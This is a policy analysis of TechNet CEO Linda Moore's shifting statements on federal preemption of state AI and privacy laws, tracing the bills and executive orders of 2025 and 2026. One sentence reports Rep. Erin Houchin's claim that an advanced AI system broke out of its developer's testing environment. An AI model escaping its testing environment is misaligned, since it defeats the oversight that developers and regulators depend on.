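Moore first argued for a single national standard in consumer privacy. In 2023 she wrote to a congressional subcommittee about a "confusing 50-state privacy patchwork", and told CEO Update that legislators in about 46 states had proposed well over 100 privacy bills, which often conflicted. She called the changing rules "a real drag on the economy" and worried that small businesses would close if they couldn't afford the legal costs. She wanted consumers to have the right to access, correct and delete their data, and businesses to know exactly what their duties were. But she said "the most important thing" was for a federal law to preempt state laws, because otherwise it would only add a "51st" standard.

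TechNet still wants that law. In its federal principles for 2026, TechNet paired a national privacy standard with "a risk-based approach to AI".

### The same argument, applied to AI

Moore's case for a national AI law also starts from the number of rules that states are proposing. She argues that these rules conflict, that complying with them holds companies back, and that this weakens the United States against its competitors, so Congress should replace them with a single federal standard. Her argument also depends on that standard protecting people about as well as the state laws it replaced, a premise she seldom states. She named the rights a federal privacy law should contain, but took longer to say what an AI law should require.

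The small-business part of the argument also applies poorly to AI laws. A dry cleaner that keeps customer records would have to obey a privacy law. Small firms also have a stake in state laws on how businesses use AI, but they have almost none in laws like SB 53, which apply only to companies that train frontier models.

In October 2023, shortly before President Biden's executive order on AI, TechNet published a federal AI framework, which it presented as a way to address AI's risks while keeping the country's lead. In March 2025 TechNet asked the new Trump administration to "set federal guardrails to preempt state regulation", to rely on existing laws where possible, and to base technical standards on industry practice.

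### 2025: stopping the states first

In mid-2025 some Republicans in Congress tried to halt state AI laws before agreeing on a federal replacement. A budget bill contained a ten-year moratorium on them, and Republican senators Ted Cruz of Texas and Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee agreed to pause state laws on the development of AI models. Moore applauded the senators in a TechNet statement, undated but apparently from the days before the Senate voted. She said the pause would give Congress a chance to pass a framework that "balances innovation with accountability".

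On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip the moratorium from the bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). At least one of the two senators who wrote the agreement must therefore have voted to remove the moratorium. State lawmakers, attorneys general, consumer advocates and some Republicans had opposed it, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*.

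Later that month Moore said TechNet "strongly supports" the administration's AI Action Plan, which covers AI infrastructure, workforce training, deregulation and competition with China. She was "especially grateful" that the administration was willing to work with industry on best practices. She did not mention state laws. TechNet said the plan reflected many of its March recommendations but did not list them. In September, according to TechNet, Moore was "grateful" to Cruz for his work on a federal AI framework.

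Trump addressed state AI laws again on December 11, 2025, when he signed Executive Order 14365. In it, he directed the attorney general to form a task force whose "sole responsibility" was to challenge those laws, and he cut off states with "onerous" AI laws from some federal broadband money. Moore called the order "an important step" toward clear and consistent rules, and TechNet quoted her as saying that states had introduced more than 1,000 AI bills that year.

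The order could not repeal any of those laws. Alan Butler, who leads the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy and civil liberties group, wrote that the president had no authority to "eliminate" state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) covers EPIC's objections to this and later federal measures. The threat of litigation may still have influenced Colorado. In May 2026, before any court had ruled on lawsuits from the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI, the state replaced its 2024 AI Act with a law based mainly on notices. EPIC said the new law removed "many important safety and testing requirements".

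### 2026: from "applaud" to "welcome"

On March 20, 2026, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". Moore responded in a TechNet statement with her most detailed description of the law she wanted. She said the law should focus on high-risk uses and national security, have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) develop "science-based standards for trustworthy AI", and avoid a patchwork of state laws while protecting consumers and workers. She did not say whether developers should have to publish safety plans, hire auditors or report incidents, which were the main questions in the state laws she wanted Congress to replace.

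Moore was also fairly restrained about the White House framework. She said TechNet "appreciate[d] the administration's leadership on AI", while the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Lauds Unified National Framework Governing AI* (2026) opened with "We applaud President Trump".

By contrast, TechNet endorsed nine bills without reservation on April 28. They would pay for AI research and education, help small businesses adopt AI, improve access to data, and speed up permits and power lines. As TechNet described them, none would impose safety duties on companies that build frontier models.

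On June 2 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, on AI and cybersecurity. The order gave agencies until August 1 to design a voluntary process for frontier developers to consult the government before releasing a model (Rubin, Gass and colleagues, 2026, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework*). It disclaimed any power to require licenses or prior approval (Alston & Bird, *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*). Moore said TechNet "applauds" the administration, and praised the order for promoting "the secure development and deployment of advanced AI models".

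Two days later Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would have required frontier developers to publish transparency reports and report critical safety incidents. Large frontier developers would also have had to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and hire government-licensed auditors to check their work twice a year. In return, the act would have preempted state laws "specifically regulating the development of" AI models for three years, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The main federal duties would also have expired after three years.

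The draft included versions of three bills that TechNet had endorsed in April. One of them would give the government's AI standards center a permanent legal basis. But Moore did not endorse the draft. She said Americans "rightly want confidence" that companies develop AI with safeguards, transparency and accountability, and that the draft "should help advance the long-overdue conversation" about national rules. TechNet said she looked forward to "being part of these discussions".

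The sponsors turned part of the draft into the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced on July 23. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out three tiers:

- Every developer of a model above 10^26 operations would have to publish a report on each new model and report critical safety incidents.
- Developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would also need a published safety framework and an annual compliance audit.
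- Those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending would need a licensed outside body to assess continuously whether they were keeping catastrophic risk at an acceptable level.

Fines could reach $1 million per violation per day. If a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, the commerce secretary could suspend its development, release or internal use.

The bill also barred states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers about catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Trahan's office said this clause targeted laws such as SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315.

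Moore called the June proposal "a constructive starting point", but in July she welcomed "the continued evolution of the conversation" rather than the bill itself. According to TechNet, she said the country needed a federal framework for "evaluating national security risks" while "ensuring safeguards exist". She did not mention audits or the government's power to suspend a model. Nor did she mention a patchwork of state laws, although the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) gave preventing one as a purpose of the bill. That omission alone does not show that she had stopped wanting preemption.

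| Date | Measure | New binding duties for AI developers | Moore's wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | Cruz-Blackburn pause | None | "applaud" |
| July 2025 | AI Action Plan | None | "strongly supports" |
| December 2025 | Executive Order 14365 | None | "an important step" |
| March 2026 | White House legislative framework | None unless Congress acted | "appreciate the administration's leadership" |
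| June 2026 | Executive Order 14409 | None; cooperation voluntary | "applauds" |
| June 2026 | Great American AI Act draft | Safety plans, audits, incident reports | "should help advance the long-overdue conversation" |
| July 2026 | FRONTIER Act | Safety plans, audits, incident reports, emergency orders | "welcome the continued evolution of the conversation" |

Moore spoke most strongly in favor of measures that put no new binding duties on developers. The obvious explanation is that TechNet's members prefer voluntary arrangements. TechNet may also have been holding back its endorsement, as lobbies usually do while they can still negotiate over the text, and the June draft was explicitly a request for comments. Or its members may have disagreed about the two proposals, as Anthropic had disagreed with TechNet over SB 53.

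Safeguards and national security became more prominent in Moore's statements in 2026. She had supported guardrails in principle since 2023, but in 2025 she mostly talked about innovation and competition with China. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, dates a wider change in Washington to April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented ability in cyberattacks. Trump officials who had dismissed such risks began to take them seriously. In July, Erin Houchin, a Republican sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, said that an advanced AI system had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week. These events probably influenced Moore's language, but she had named national security as a priority in March, before the Mythos announcement.

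Moore supports security testing in general, but that leaves open how strict the tests should be. In October, TechNet (2026) urged NIST to keep its proposed standards for evaluating AI models flexible and risk-based.

### How strong is the patchwork argument?

Moore said the bills that states introduced in 2025 had created "a maze of conflicting and unworkable requirements", but a bill requires nothing until it becomes law. The Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which also favors preemption, counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced that year and 131 enacted. The number introduced is therefore weaker evidence for her claim than it sounds. The bills that were not enacted still made work for TechNet's state lobbyists, which may be why the total matters so much to a trade association.

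The total of 131 new laws in a year does not show how many apply to the same companies, or how many conflict. Even 131 would be a lot if most applied to the same companies. Two laws strictly conflict only if obeying one means breaking the other. If they merely differ, a company can often follow the stricter one everywhere, though this means some duplicate paperwork.

State laws on frontier models are more alike than the word "patchwork" suggests. DLA Piper found that the Great American AI Act borrowed heavily from the California and New York laws and a similar one in Illinois. Of the three, only the Illinois law requires outside audits. A developer that complied with the Illinois law would presumably have done much of the work needed to comply with the other two.

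The argument is stronger for broader laws that reach companies using AI. In spring 2026, while Colorado was cutting back its law, Connecticut's governor signed a broad new one, SB 5, despite CCIA's warning that it risked "a fragmented regulatory environment". A business operating in both states would have good reason to want one standard. But the FRONTIER Act would do little for that business because it would leave in place state rules for companies that deploy or use AI. It would mainly create uniform rules where state laws are already similar.

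Evidence on compliance costs is thin. CCIA's chief economist estimated in November 2025 that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that (94 percent) is extra tax revenue he expects from faster AI adoption. The estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity, and it does not measure what any company spends to comply with state laws.

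In comments to the White House science office, TechNet (2025) also blamed fragmented state laws for slow AI adoption. In the same passage, it blamed uncoordinated guidance from federal agencies and older laws that require a human to make certain decisions. It did not estimate how much of the delay came from state laws.

The most serious objection is that people would lose protections if Congress removed state laws without adopting strong rules of its own. EPIC made this point about a House privacy bill in its *Testimony on H.R. 8413, the SECURE Data Act*, arguing that weak rules with broad preemption are "worse than no federal data privacy law at all". It said the bill's standard was weaker than the weakest state law. Moore's warning about a 51st standard is a reason for preemption once the federal rules are good enough, but it does not show that they are.

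Applied to AI, EPIC's objection is strongest against the 2025 pause, which would have stopped state laws on model development while Congress was still working on a replacement. Executive Order 14365 had a similar weakness. The June 2026 draft did offer federal rules, but it would have preempted state laws on developing any AI model while imposing safety duties only on frontier models, leaving a gap for smaller ones.

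The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project said in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* that the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling". Bullock thought it was the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but harmful overall because it preempted so much.

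The sponsors reasonably answered that the most advanced systems are "built in one state and used in all 50". A national law would protect people in states that have no frontier law. The FRONTIER Act also went further than SB 53 by requiring outside audits. In a release carried by Capitol Releases, Trahan's office said the sponsors had narrowed the preemption over seven weeks of consultation. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* still objected that the bill would override state safeguards and give whistleblowers no way to report violations. By then much of the disagreement was about how far preemption should extend.

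### A federal floor

On November 19, 2026, Trahan instead proposed "floor preemption," under which the FRONTIER Act would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in force. She released only a summary, with the full text to follow, according to Targeted News Service. It is unclear whether Obernolte agrees with the change.

A floor would answer much of EPIC's objection, but it conflicts with the reasoning Moore used on privacy, because companies would still have to follow the federal law and every stricter state law. If the federal law were demanding, states might have little reason to add to it, and the practical difference would then be small. Someone would also have to decide which laws count as "more protective". A state could, for example, require more frequent audits than Congress but allow more time to report an incident.

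The bill is unlikely to pass in its current form. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as pending in committee, and it will expire with this Congress in early January. Democrats will then control the House, and some want more than transparency and audits. In October a House Democrat proposed making it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. TechNet's coalition had fought developer liability in SB 1047.

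TechNet's announcements from September 25 to November 20 include no response to Trahan's proposal, but she published it only a day before they end, so the lack of a response means little. They also include no statement on calls to slow frontier development, or on the accord that the White House reached with AI companies on September 29. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* that at the accord's launch the vice president praised working with these companies instead of regulating them.

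The White House set up a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, to carry out the accord with six frontier developers. It may let industry leaders create their own body to set safety and security standards, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026). TechNet sent the task force recommendations on "responsible super intelligence (SI) innovation" on November 12, but its summary of the letter does not mention the accord, so Moore's views on the accord, a federal floor and slower development are unknown.
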